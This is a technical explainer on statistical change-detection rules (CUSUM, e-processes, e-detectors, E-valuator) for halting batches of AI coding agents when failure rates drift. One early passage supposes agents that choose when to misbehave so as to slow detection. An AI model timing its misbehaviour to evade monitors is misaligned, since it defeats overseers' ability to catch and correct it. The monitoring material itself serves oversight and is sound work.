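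In *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, Tajer (2026) showed how to compute the shortest delay by Pollak's measure for a given, finite ARL, and how to compute rules that come arbitrarily close to it. Before this, the best rule was not known in general. Tajer's rules resemble the Shiryaev–Roberts chart but can change their weights and limits between observations. In one pass/fail model, Tajer proved that the optimum beats every Shiryaev–Roberts chart with a constant limit, even one with the best starting value.

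Veeravalli and Banerjee credit later work by Moustakides with a way to choose between the two measures, which is to suppose that an opponent picks the change point to make detection as slow as possible. Lorden's measure applies if the opponent can see the results so far, and Pollak's if the opponent knows only how the rule performs on average. An overloaded model service's failures don't depend on the batch's results, so Pollak's measure is pessimistic enough for them. Lorden's is safer if the agents might choose when to misbehave. The choice makes no difference for the CUSUM, because its delay is the same by both measures.

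All of these optimality results assume that runs are independent and that the team knows the failure rates before and after the change. (Some rules, covered in the next section, guarantee a false-alarm rate without any model of drift.)

### Information per run

When false alarms are rare, the best rules by either measure have roughly the same delay:

delay ≈ ln(healthy ARL) / information per run

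The information per run is the average CUSUM score after drift, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For pass/fail results it is

I₁ = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

which is 0.105 in the standing example. The reasoning is simple. To limit false alarms to one per A runs, a chart has to wait until the evidence reaches about ln A, and each drifted run adds 0.105 on average.

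With a healthy ARL of 3,905, the formula gives 8.27/0.105, or 79 runs, while the table above gives 47. The formula is an asymptotic approximation for very rare false alarms, and it leaves out constants that matter at the scale of a batch. In particular, a CUSUM limit of ln A guarantees a healthy ARL of at least A, but the actual ARL is usually much longer. A limit of 8.27 would give an ARL of around 60,000 here.

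The formula is much better at predicting how the delay changes. Doubling the healthy ARL adds ln 2/0.105, or 6.6 runs, to the delay, and making false stops ten times rarer adds 22 runs. When drift is large, false stops can therefore be made much rarer with little added delay.

For the delay itself, an approximation by David Siegmund is more accurate. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses it because it is simple, and notes that Woodall and Adams recommended it in 1993. For a CUSUM on measurements, in units of their standard deviation, it is

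ARL ≈ (exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), with b = H + 1.166

H is the alarm limit, and Δ, which is negative in a healthy process, is the average amount each observation adds to the sum. The sum moves in jumps and usually overshoots its boundaries, and the 1.166 corrects for this.

For the pass/fail scores used here, the formula takes the form

healthy ARL ≈ (eᵇ − b − 1) / I₀

drifted ARL ≈ (e⁻ᵇ + b − 1) / I₁

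where I₀ = 0.0915 is the average amount by which a healthy run lowers the sum, ignoring resets, and b is again the limit plus a correction for jumps. A healthy ARL of 3,905 requires b = 5.90, and the drifted ARL is then (0.003 + 4.90)/0.105, or 47 runs. For a 5% chance of a false stop, the same formulas give a delay of 53 runs, against the 54 given earlier for a limit of 6.2.

The CUSUM depends heavily on a correct baseline. If the true healthy failure rate is 22% instead of 20%, its healthy ARL falls from 3,905 to about 1,600, and the chance of a false stop rises from 10% to 22%. For the rule that stops after five failures in a row, the same error raises that chance only from 10% to 15%. A baseline estimated from 500 runs can easily be wrong by two percentage points, so the CUSUM needs a higher limit, which gives up part of its advantage.

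### Drift too small to catch

Suppose the tasks are harder, so that 42% of runs normally fail, and a change in the model raises this to 46%. A drifted run now carries only 0.0033 units of information, about a thirtieth as much as in the standing example. With a healthy ARL of 3,905, Siegmund's approximation gives b = 2.80 and a delay of

(0.06 + 1.80) / 0.00326 ≈ 570 runs

The batch ends at 400.

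This estimate is slightly too pessimistic, because the exponential formula overstates the chance of a false stop here. The chart moves in such small steps that it climbs slowly from zero, and only about 4% of healthy batches would reach the limit, not the 10% the formula predicts. If the team lowers the limit until 10% of healthy batches reach it, the average delay falls to about 460 runs, which is still longer than the batch.

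A better chart can't fix this, since Moustakides proved that no rule improves on the CUSUM's worst-case delay. Comparing one night with the next isn't enough either, because the difference between the failure rates of two batches of 400 runs has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the change itself. The team needs either more runs, pooled over many nights, or a more informative signal, such as the share of tests passed on large tasks. Halving a small rise in the failure rate cuts the information per run to about a quarter, so any stopping rule is useless within one batch if the drift is small enough.

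### Runs already in progress

The delays so far count only finished runs. When agents work in parallel, other runs are still in progress when the alarm is raised, and drift may have affected them too.

If 50 agents each need an hour per task, 400 tasks take eight hours. Suppose a faulty update affects every run that starts after it. For the first hour, only runs that started before the update finish, so the chart has nothing to detect. The affected runs then finish at a rate of 50 an hour, and the CUSUM raises its alarm after 47 of them on average, nearly two hours after the update. By then another 50 runs have started, so the update has affected 97 runs, more than twice the delay shown in the table.

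If those 97 runs all finish, they contain about 39 failures instead of 19, and 58 passes that someone may have to recheck. A better chart that cuts the delay from 47 runs to 40 reduces the exposure by only 7%. Using 25 agents instead of 50 reduces it by 26%, but the batch takes twice as long. Cancelling unfinished runs also limits the damage.

Running tasks in parallel makes the end of a batch very hard to protect. If the update arrives after run 310, all 400 tasks will have started before a typical alarm, so the halt saves nothing. The team can still use the alarm to identify which results to distrust.

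### Weighing bad runs against needless halts

Albert Shiryaev gave the problem its classic cost model, which Veeravalli and Banerjee set out. Drift has a known chance ρ of beginning at each run. The cost is the average delay plus a penalty for a false alarm, and the best rule is to track the probability that drift has already begun and to halt when it reaches a fixed level. If the probability was p after the last run, it first rises to

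p̃ = p + (1 − p)ρ

because drift may have begun since. The new result then changes it to

p̃Λ / (p̃Λ + 1 − p̃)

where Λ is 2 for a failure and 0.75 for a pass, as in the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic.

Let ρ be 1 in 4,000, so that drift occurs in about 10% of batches of 400. Even if the first five runs all fail, the probability that drift has begun is only about 1.5%, because drift rarely begins that early.

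With a CUSUM, the costs are easy to work out by hand. Suppose that 10% of batches drift, early enough for the alarm to come well before the end. Each drifted run costs $10 in wasted computation and rechecking. A false stop costs $200 in lost hours, since a resumable queue preserves the finished work. With 50 runs in progress at the alarm, the expected cost per batch is approximately

0.9 × chance of a false stop × $200 + 0.1 × (delay + 50) × $10

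| Chance of a false stop | Healthy ARL | Average delay | Expected cost per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 40 runs | $126 |
| 10% | 3,800 | 47 runs | $115 |
| 5% | 7,800 | 53 runs | $112 |
| 1% | 39,800 | 69 runs | $121 |
| 0.1% | 400,000 | 91 runs | $141 |

The cheapest setting is a false-stop rate near 5%, but any rate from 1% to 10% costs at most $9 more. Having no rule costs much more. If drift begins at run 100, it spoils 300 runs, for an expected cost of $300 per batch. Stopping after five failures in a row would cost about $195.

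The best setting also has a simple formula. If q is the chance that a batch drifts, c the cost of a drifted run and F the cost of a false stop, the best chance of a false stop is about

(q / (1 − q)) × (c / F) / I₁

which is 0.111 × 0.05/0.105, or 5.3%, in this case. It comes from setting the cost of a little more delay equal to the saving from slightly fewer false stops. If a false stop costs $2,000 because the queue can't resume, the best chance falls to 0.5%. The number of agents isn't in the formula, because the runs in progress add the same cost at every setting. Factories use fuller versions of this calculation, beginning with Acheson Duncan's economic design of control charts.

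A 5% false-stop rate means that a healthy batch has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, but the share of alarms that are false can be much higher. If 100 of 1,000 batches drift and nearly all of those raise an alarm, 45 of the 900 healthy batches will also raise one, so about 31% of the alarms are false. If only 1% of batches drift, about 83% of the alarms are false, and whoever receives them may soon start to ignore them.

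### Dividing the allowance between charts

If a team monitors ten independent signals and each signal's chart has a 5% chance of falsely stopping a healthy batch, the team will halt about 40% of its healthy batches.

The simplest remedy is to fix a total allowance for false alarms and divide it among the charts. With a total of 5%, each of ten charts gets 0.5%. The chance of at least one false alarm then stays within 5% however the signals are related, because it is never greater than the sum of the separate chances. The added delay is fairly small. A CUSUM's delay grows only with the logarithm of one over the allowance, as does Huang and Veeravalli's lower bound on latency. In the standing example, cutting the failure chart's allowance from 5% to 0.5% raises its delay from 53 runs to 75. With five charts at 1% each, the delay is 69 runs.

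The allowed false-stop rate needn't be split equally between charts. Suppose a team charts failures and diff sizes, and wants to detect a doubling in diff size. Each diff after the doubling provides 0.18 units of information, more than a pass or fail does. Changing the split from 2.5% each to 4.5% for failures and 0.5% for diff sizes detects a rise in failures about 6 runs sooner, but a doubling in diff size about 9 runs later. That change is worthwhile only if a rise in failures is clearly more common or more harmful, so an equal split is a reasonable default.

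Detectors that halt the batch on a single event share the 5% allowance for false stops with the charts. A detector that fires by mistake once in 10,000 runs uses 4 percentage points of it, leaving only 1 for all the charts together. At one mistake in 100,000 runs, it uses 0.4 percentage points.

Dividing the allowance is too cautious when signals move together, as the pass rate and the share of tests passed usually do. A team can correct for this by simulating batches of healthy runs, drawn at random with replacement from the baseline. It keeps each run's signals together, feeds them to every chart at once, and lowers the limits until 5% of the simulated batches end in an alarm from at least one chart. If neighbouring runs tend to fail together, the team should draw blocks of consecutive runs instead of single runs.

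The false-stop allowance also adds up across batches. With a 5% chance of a false stop per batch, a team running one batch a night can expect a false stop about every three weeks, while a team running twenty can expect an average of one a night.

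## Rules that stay valid when checked after every run

The CUSUM limits were calculated for a known failure rate and independent runs. Another family of rules keeps its false-alarm guarantee under weaker assumptions, no matter how often the results are checked. Most of these rules are recent, and they address a common misuse of ordinary tests.

### Why repeated tests go wrong

A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if a team runs it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. Each further test raises that chance. In the standing example, testing the total number of failures at run 200 and again at run 400 raises it to about 8%. Testing after every run from the twentieth onwards stops roughly a quarter of healthy batches, and a false alarm would be certain if the queue never ended.

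Statisticians have warned since the 1940s against checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted doing this.

Testing each new block of runs separately is worse, because the tests share no data. GLIDE's *Monitors*, part of the documentation for a software library that monitors AI systems, gives the chance of at least one false alarm in t such tests as 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, where α is the chance in a single test. GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* shows the same effect in 250 simulated streams of 100 blocks each. The true error rate was 30%, below the alarm threshold of 35%, and the allowed false-alarm rate was 20%. Separate tests exceeded that limit before the hundredth block, while the false-alarm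 rate of monitors designed for repeated checking stayed near zero.

### Betting against a healthy batch

An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence whose false-alarm guarantee holds however often someone checks it. It can be understood as the wealth of a gambler who bets that something is wrong. The gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes their entire wealth on every run. The payoffs must be fair, meaning that in a healthy batch the gambler gets back no more than the stake on average.

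In the standing example, a failure can double the gambler's money and a pass can multiply it by 0.75. With a 20% failure rate the average payoff is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1

so the bet is fair. These payoffs are the probability ratios from the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, and the logarithm of the gambler's wealth is the running sum in Wald's test. Ramdas and colleagues explain that this bet makes wealth grow fastest if the failure rate really does rise to 40%.

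A fair gambler can get lucky, but Ville's inequality limits how lucky. It states that the chance of wealth ever reaching 1/α in a healthy batch is at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching 1/α. Quitting can't turn a fair game into a profitable one, so the average final wealth is still at most 1. Gamblers who reach the threshold leave with at least 1/α, and the others leave with at least zero. Therefore

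1 ≥ (1/α) × chance of reaching 1/α

and the chance is at most α. For a 5% false-stop rate, the rule halts when wealth reaches 20. Five failures at the start of a batch would be enough, because they bring wealth to 32.

The bet remains valid if the healthy failure rate is below 20%, since the average payoff is then below 1. It is also valid when tasks differ in difficulty, provided that each run's payoffs are fair for that task's expected failure rate. Runs needn't be independent, but the chance of failure has to stay at or below the baseline whatever happened in earlier runs. A temporary service fault violates that condition. If a fault raises the failure rate to 60% for twenty runs, the average payoff rises to 1.5 and the gambler's expected wealth grows more than 3,000-fold, even though the fault then clears by itself.

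The guarantee also weakens if the baseline is wrong. If the true healthy rate is 22%, the ceiling on false stops rises from 5% to 10%. A team can protect against this by betting against every plausible healthy rate at once. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) describes an e-process for such a range as the lowest wealth across many simultaneous games, one for each possible rate. If 500 baseline runs give an interval of 17% to 24%, the team only needs to set payoffs that are fair at 24%. But each drifted run then adds an average of 0.063 to the logarithm of wealth, instead of 0.105, so detection takes about 1.7 times as long.

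The threshold of 1/α (20 when α = 0.05) is also slightly higher than necessary, because wealth usually jumps past it instead of landing on it, and a batch can end below it with some wealth left. De la Peña, Ly and colleagues (2026) derive an exact formula for this slack in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*. A team that commits to a batch length can use the formula to choose a lower threshold, but loses the guarantee if it extends the batch.

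### Why one bet is not enough

If drift begins with the first run, the gambler's wealth reaches 20 after about 30 runs on average, while a CUSUM with the same false-stop rate takes 54 runs to stop. The wealth rule works less well when drift begins later.

As in Wald's test without resets, a long healthy period builds up a loss that later failures must offset. After 200 healthy runs, the logarithm of wealth has fallen by about 18. It then takes about 175 drifted runs to bring wealth back to its starting value of 1, and another 29 to reach the alarm threshold of 20. Only 200 runs remain in the batch, so roughly half of such batches end without an alarm.

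*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the detection delay of a single bet can grow in proportion to the number of healthy observations before the change. Monitors that compare a long-run average with a threshold have a similar weakness. GLIDE's documentation warns that a long stable history delays GLIDE's alarms, so it suggests averaging only recent blocks.

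### A new bet at every run

In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) solve this by starting a new bet with one unit of money at every run. Bets that began early in a healthy batch have lost nearly everything by the time drift begins, but the newest still have most of their money. An *e-detector* combines the values of all the bets into one number. Their sum gives the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, and their maximum gives Page's CUSUM on a different scale.

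The guarantee changes because the gambler keeps adding money, having put in t units by run t. Since every bet is fair, the expected total at any stopping point is at most the expected number of runs. Halting when the total reaches A therefore guarantees a healthy ARL of at least A, as it did for the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. In a healthy stream, the expected total keeps growing, and the total can eventually reach A.

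A rule with a finite healthy ARL (the average time to a false alarm when nothing is wrong) is certain to give a false alarm eventually if nothing goes wrong. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas point out that any chance of never stopping makes that average infinite.

You can't infer much about the risk of a false alarm in one night from the ARL alone. For example, a rule that halts half of all batches at run 1 and the rest at run 15,999 has an ARL of 8,000. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that e-detectors can't behave this way, because their chance of a false alarm by run t is at most t/A. To keep that chance within 5% over a batch of 400 runs, A has to be at least 8,000.

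Equivalently, the gambler divides one unit equally among the 400 possible starting points and halts when the total reaches 20. Every amount is 400 times smaller, so the alarm comes at the same moment, and Ville's inequality again limits the chance of a false stop to 5%. An e-detector therefore does control that chance for a batch of known length.

A queue with no fixed end can't give every bet an equal share, because infinitely many equal shares would add up to more than one unit. Later bets have to start with smaller and smaller shares. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives suitable weights and shows that the extra delay grows with the logarithm of the change point. The worst-case delay is therefore unbounded, so people who monitor open-ended streams usually settle for a guaranteed ARL.

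With A at 8,000, the sum of the bets takes about 60 runs to detect drift in the standing example, slightly longer than the CUSUM with a limit of 6.2. The largest bet takes about 80 runs with the same threshold. Shin and colleagues note that this threshold can be very conservative for the CUSUM version, and they recommend the sum when a team cannot reliably calculate a tighter limit.

E-detectors are most useful for signals that follow no standard distribution. Shin and colleagues applied one to the Cleveland Cavaliers' point margin in each basketball game from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average before any improvement was −1 or worse. The detector, which was guaranteed to average at least 1,000 games before a false alarm, signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

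The same method works for the share of tests failed on a large task, since that share always lies between 0 and 1. It doesn't have to follow a bell curve. If the share averages at most 10% when the batch is healthy, a fair payoff for a share x is 1 + 2(x − 0.1). A run that fails every test multiplies the stake by 2.8, and one that fails none multiplies it by 0.8.

The gambler still has to guess how high the failure rate will drift. Splitting each new stake equally between a bet on 30% and a bet on 40% covers both possibilities. If the rate rises to 40%, the split adds at most about 7 runs to the delay compared with staking everything on 40%.

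### Conformal test martingales

Unlike the bets so far, a *conformal test martingale* does not require a healthy failure rate or an upper limit on it. It tests whether the results are exchangeable, which means that every order of the same results is equally likely. Shuffling the queue makes task difficulty exchangeable even when the tasks are very different, so a lasting change in the results is evidence that something other than task difficulty has changed.

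As with diff sizes earlier, the method gives each new result a rank from 0 to 1, but it compares the result with all results so far and breaks ties at random. As long as the results are exchangeable, the ranks are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, and each is independent of the ones before. The gambler bets that the ranks will be unusually high or low, and Ville's inequality applies to the winnings.

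Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, tested this on a program that predicted wine quality. They trained it on white wines, then fed it either more white wines or 1,599 red ones. With one prediction method, the gambler's wealth rose to around 10⁷⁰ on the reds. In a further comparison with an alarm threshold of 100, which limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm to 1%, the median delay ranged from 29 to 720 wines. The size of the prediction error was a poor signal, and the signed error worked better.

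In some of their tests, the wealth stopped growing because the red wines had joined the comparison group and no longer looked unusual. This is a serious problem for pass/fail results in a short batch. Suppose that 20% of the first 200 runs fail, so that a new failure ranks between 0.8 and 1. The gambler bets on ranks above 0.8, with the same payoffs as before. Just after drift begins, 40% of ranks are above 0.8. But every drifted run joins the comparison group, and after 100 of them the share has fallen to 30%, where the wealth barely grows. By then it has gained only about 4.4 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 10.5 for a bet against a known 20% rate. Even with a new bet at every run, that usually isn't enough to trigger an alarm with a 5% false-stop limit.

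Starting the comparison group with 500 baseline runs slows this decay. By a rough calculation, the restarted rule then detects drift after about 80 runs. But the baseline runs have to be exchangeable with tonight's healthy runs, which brings back much of the assumption the method was supposed to avoid.

Restarting also helps with more detailed signals. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas simulated a shift of 1.2 standard deviations in a measurement and compared restarted bets with a single conformal bet. Restarts helped more when the shift came later, and they cut the detection delay by a factor of about 350 for the latest shifts.

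Saha and Ramdas offer another way to avoid a fixed baseline. They run a separate detector for every distribution that could have held throughout, and raise an alarm only when all the detectors reach the threshold. For pass/fail results, an alarm means that no single failure rate can explain the whole batch. Neither method can detect drift in a batch that is bad from start to finish, because the batch contains no change.

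### Planned looks

A team that needs only a few checks can use a *group-sequential test*, which divides the allowance for false alarms among planned checks. The team might use little of a 5% allowance early and keep most of it for the end. Because successive checks share most of their data, the team can account for the overlap and set less cautious limits than an equal division would.

Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* compares such tests with always-valid ones, including a type that Netflix and several other companies use. Spotify simulated experiments with two groups of 500 users, a 5% allowance and a real difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the groups. Power is the share of experiments in which a test found the difference.

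| Test | Power with 14 looks | Power with a look after every observation |
|---|---|---|
| Group-sequential, correct sample size | 90% to 93% | Not practical |
| Always-valid | 67% to 72% | 71% to 77% |
| 5% divided equally among the looks | 75% | 40% |

The always-valid tests had less power partly because their actual false-alarm rates were only 1% to 3%, well below the allowed rate. The group-sequential test depends on the planned sample size. When Spotify planned for 750 users per group and got 500, power fell to 83% with one way of dividing the allowed false-alarm rate among the checks and 72% with another. When the experiment reached twice its planned size, the false-alarm rate rose to 7% or 8%.

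A batch's known length favours planned looks, but Spotify tested for a difference that was present from the start, and drift usually starts later. Suppose a team checks the total number of failures every 50 runs and drift begins at run 200. At run 250 the batch has about 60 failures instead of the expected 50, an excess of only 1.6 standard deviations. The alarm typically comes at run 300, when the excess reaches 2.9 standard deviations. This delay of 100 runs is nearly twice that of the CUSUM. Group-sequential tests are a better fit for comparing two versions of an agent on the same tasks, where any difference should exist from the first run.

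### E-valuator

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, first published December 2025, revised May 2026) applies these ideas to AI agents. The method monitors a single run and stops it early if it looks likely to fail. After each action, a verifier (a second model that judges the agent's work) scores the run. E-valuator turns the sequence of scores into a decision with a known false-alarm rate. A false alarm is a flag on a run that would have succeeded.

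Accurate scores alone don't achieve this. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which a verifier assigns a 0.5% chance of success to 99% of runs and a 50% chance to the rest, and both estimates are correct. Flagging only the runs with a chance of 1% or less would still flag about half of all successful runs, because the first group is 99 times as large as the second.

E-valuator instead calculates a density ratio, the probability of the scores so far in a failing run divided by their probability in a successful one. If g is the estimated chance of success given those scores and π is the overall success rate, the ratio is

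M = ((1 − g)/g) × (π/(1 − π))

The method learns g by logistic regression from past runs with known outcomes, using a separate model for each step. If these estimates were perfect, M would be an e-process and the threshold could be 1/α. Because they aren't perfect, E-valuator sets the threshold from a second set of past runs. It records the highest value of M in each successful run and picks a threshold near the top of these values. With confidence 1 − δ, this threshold flags at most a share α of future successful runs.

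This requires a minimum number of successful runs, n, in the second set:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 28.4, so the method needs at least 29 successful runs. With fewer, no finite threshold meets the guarantee, and E-valuator never flags anything. Since the method uses half of the past runs to learn the ratio, a team whose agents succeed 80% of the time would need about 73 past runs. Far more would be better, since a few hundred runs worked well in the experiments and 100 gave more variable results.

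Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three mathematics datasets (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three question-answering datasets (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). It kept false alarms within the chosen limit on all six. On HotpotQA with a 40% limit, it caught 78% of failing runs and flagged 31% of successful ones. Using the raw verifier scores caught 84% of failures but flagged 60% of successes. Applying the same threshold procedure to the raw scores caught only 36% of failures, so the density ratio accounts for much of the benefit. On MATH, stopping flagged runs early kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens.

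None of the datasets involves changing a codebase, the agents used models that are now old, and the limits in these examples are much too loose for a batch. A bigger problem is that E-valuator tests each run separately and assumes that successful runs keep resembling past ones. A change of model halfway through the night can alter the scores of successful runs and void the guarantee. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) also calibrates on whole runs, and acknowledges that exchangeability between runs is often too strong an assumption for real agent systems because their tools, documents and users change.

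To control false stops for a batch in this way, a team would have to calibrate on whole healthy batches. It would run its chart on each one, record the highest value, and choose a threshold from those values. The same formula would then apply, with batches in place of runs. A 5% false-stop limit with 95% confidence needs 59 healthy batches, or about two months of nightly work with the same model and tools. The guarantee would hold however the runs within a batch depend on each other, even if failures are bunched. A more practical use of E-valuator is to treat its flags as one more signal and accumulate them on a chart, with the rate at which healthy runs are flagged as the baseline.

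### What the guarantees leave out

| Method | Guarantee when nothing has drifted | Main assumption | Drift it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single e-process | At most a chance α of ever stopping | Failure risk never exceeds the baseline, whatever came before | Drift after a long healthy period |
| E-detector | ARL of at least A, and at most a t/A chance of stopping by run t | Same as for a single e-process | Drift much smaller than the bets assume |
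| Conformal test martingale | Either of the above, depending on how the bets start | Exchangeable results | Drift from the first run, or drift that becomes normal |
| Group-sequential test | At most a chance α over all planned looks | Known healthy rate and final sample size | Drift late in the batch |
| E-valuator | With confidence 1 − δ, flags at most a share α of successful runs | Future successes resemble past ones | Drift that the verifier's scores don't reflect |

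These guarantees limit false alarms but not missed drift, so a rule that never halts satisfies them all. Saha and Ramdas show that in an open-ended stream, a strict limit on the chance of ever giving a false alarm makes the average detection delay infinite, because some changes never trigger an alarm.

For a single bet based on probability ratios, the chance of a miss can be calculated from healthy runs alone. De la Peña and colleagues prove that it equals the average final wealth across healthy batches, with batches that reached the threshold counted as zero. This holds only if drift begins with the first run and has exactly the size the bet assumes.

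A team can simulate any other kind of drift with recorded results. To imitate a rise in the failure rate from 20% to 40%, it takes a healthy batch, picks a change point at random, and turns a quarter of the passes after that point into failures. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how often the rule halts in time and how often the batch finishes without an alarm.

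## What to do after an alarm

A controller can respond to an alarm in steps, starting with those that are easy to reverse, instead of immediately ending the batch for the night. It stops launching new runs, decides whether to let current runs finish, holds back unmerged results, and runs a few test tasks to check the agents. It then resumes the queue or ends the batch.

### Pausing the queue

Stopping new launches does little harm, because the remaining tasks stay in the queue. Whether to cancel the runs in progress depends on what caused the alarm. After a dangerous event, such as a deletion outside the workspace, the controller should cancel them at once. After an alarm from accumulated failures, letting them finish provides fresh evidence. With 50 runs in progress, the chance that 15 or more fail is about 95% after drift and about 6% in a healthy batch. But waiting can take an hour, and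 drifted runs cost money too.

Finished results should stay unmerged in the meantime. Medical laboratories take the same precaution when they find errors by measuring control samples with known values. *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory* (Gruber, Hausch and Mueller, 2024) advises a laboratory that confirms an error to stop measuring patients' samples, stop issuing reports, or both. Operators can prepare for an alarm by routinely holding each result until, say, 60 later runs are on the chart, which takes 72 minutes in the standing example. Results that later tasks build on can't be held that long, so someone may have to undo their merges after an alarm.

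A pause costs less than a full halt, so it can have a lower alarm limit. In the earlier cost example, a false stop cost $200 and the best false-stop rate was about 5% per batch. Suppose a pause costs $20 in test tasks and idle time. The same formula then allows about 0.53 false pauses per healthy batch. The CUSUM limit falls from 6.2 to about 3.9, and the average delay falls from 53 runs to 32. False pauses cost about $10 per batch, and stopping sooner saves about $20 if the test tasks reveal the drift.

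Under a two-threshold rule, the controller pauses the batch when the sum reaches 3.9 and tests the agents. If they do well, it resumes with the sum unchanged and doesn't pause again until the sum has returned to zero. If the sum reaches 6.2, the controller halts the batch until a person has looked at it. About one false pause in ten goes on to reach the upper limit, so the chance of a false stop is still 5%. If the test tasks miss real drift, the upper limit catches it about 21 runs later, which is no worse than having no pause.

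Laboratories also use two levels. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* cites a requirement to define separate alarm and action thresholds. Gruber and colleagues distinguish warning rules, which need not stop the work, from rejection rules, which must. One common rule is triggered when a control measurement is more than two standard deviations from its mean. With three controls, this rule gives a false alarm 13% of the time when the process is healthy, so Gruber and colleagues advise against using it as a default rejection rule.

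### Sentinel tasks

A *sentinel task* has a known answer, and a team places it in the batch to check that the agents still work normally. Healthy agents nearly always pass the best sentinels, while drifted agents often fail them. A team can find such tasks by trying candidates beforehand on the weaker model that the service falls back to when it is busy.

Suppose healthy agents fail 5% of the sentinels and the weaker model fails 30%. Given 20 sentinels, healthy agents would fail four or more about 2% of the time, and the weaker model would do so 89% of the time. A test with 20 ordinary tasks would detect drift only 58% of the time at a similar false alarm rate.

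A sentinel can itself go wrong, for instance if an earlier agent edited its files. Gruber and colleagues recommend that laboratories open a fresh vial of the same material when a control fails. Repeating the test on the old vial isn't enough, because the second result will probably fall within the limits by chance. The equivalent for a batch is to rerun the whole set of sentinels from clean copies, instead of retrying the failed ones until they pass.

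A more serious problem is that controls may not behave like real samples. Gruber and colleagues warn that a control can then signal an error when patients' results are fine, or look normal when those results are wrong. Sentinels that run in a clean folder will not detect a fault in the shared files, and very easy ones will still pass if the model is weaker. Laboratories generally use controls at two or more concentrations, ideally with one near the value at which a doctor's decision would change. A team should similarly include sentinels close to the limit of what its agents can do.

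### Estimating when drift began

The CUSUM's last zero marks the most likely change point because the running total of the scores without resets is lowest there, as *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) shows. In the example below, the chart gives an alarm at run 235.

| After run | Failures since the previous row | Total above its lowest point |
|---|---|---|
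| 166 | – | 3.73 |
| 176 | 1 | 1.83 |
| 186 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 196 | 2 | 0 |
| 206 | 4 | 1.05 |
| 216 | 5 | 3.07 |
| 226 | 4 | 4.12 |
| 235 | 5 | 6.43 |

The last zero is at run 196, so the estimated change point is run 197. But drift may have begun earlier, for example at run 187, because ten drifted runs produce two or fewer failures about 17% of the time, which would have kept the chart near zero. The estimate can also be too early if a few chance failures come just before the change. By a rough calculation for the standing example, the estimate is within eight runs of the true change point about half the time and more than 25 runs off about one time in five.

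The last zero also depends on the failure rates the chart assumes. Wu (2004), in *Bias of estimator of change point detected by a CUSUM procedure*, derived a formula for the last zero's average error when the change comes late and the limit is high. Pass/fail charts can instead use a maximum likelihood estimate, which is the change point that best fits the data. Emura and Ho (2016), in *A decision theoretic approach to change point estimation*, tried to improve on this estimate.

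A range of plausible change points is more useful than a single estimate. Saha and Ramdas (2025) showed how to calculate such a range after an alarm from any detector in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*. Their method tests every run up to the alarm as a possible change point. If drift began later than the candidate, the runs just after the candidate will look too healthy. If it began earlier, the runs just before will look too bad. The range includes every candidate that has no strong evidence of either kind against it.

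When the failure rates before and after the change are known, the test becomes very simple. A run stays in the range if the total just before it was less than

ln(2/(αr))

above its lowest point. The confidence level is 1 − α, and r is the chance that a healthy chart would have reached that run without an alarm. For 90% confidence and r = 0.97, the margin is about 3.0, so the range in the example runs from about run 170 to about run 215.

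In Saha and Ramdas's simulations of measurements, ranges meant to contain the true change point 90% of the time covered 9 to 12 observations on average when the mean shifted by one standard deviation, and about 34 when it shifted by half a standard deviation. A rise in failures from 20% to 40% is a shift of slightly less than half a standard deviation, which suggests a range of a little over 40 runs. An older interval by Wu, built around the last zero, was no narrower and contained the true change point only 77% to 84% of the time instead of the intended 90%.

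These confidence levels apply only if the alarm came after a real change. Saha and Ramdas prove that no range ending at the alarm can guarantee its confidence level without this condition if the detector is certain to give a false alarm eventually. If the rule limits the chance of a false stop to 5%, as in the standing example, a 90% range contains the change point at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time, counting early false alarms as misses.

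Small changes are hard to date even with much more data. Hore and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal changepoint localization*, examined 1,000 film reviews in which the share of positive ones fell from 60% to 40% at review 400. Their 95% interval ran from review 326 to review 463. When the reviews switched from all positive to all negative, the interval shrank to two reviews. *Changepoint localization via nested exchangeability tests* (2026) covers shifts of different sizes in the same kind of data and also reports wide intervals for weak shifts. These methods assume that the number of observations was fixed in advance, so they suit a batch that ran to its planned end but not one that an alarm cut short.

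### Which results to recheck

Only the early end of the range matters for rechecking. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives a method for finding it without knowing the distribution before or after the change. In its hypothetical example, a winery starts bottling red wine as white by mistake at bottle 400. The method's lower bound was 387, so the winery could release the first 386 bottles as white with 90% confidence. The method assumes that the results after the change are exchangeable, which a fault that keeps getting worse would violate.

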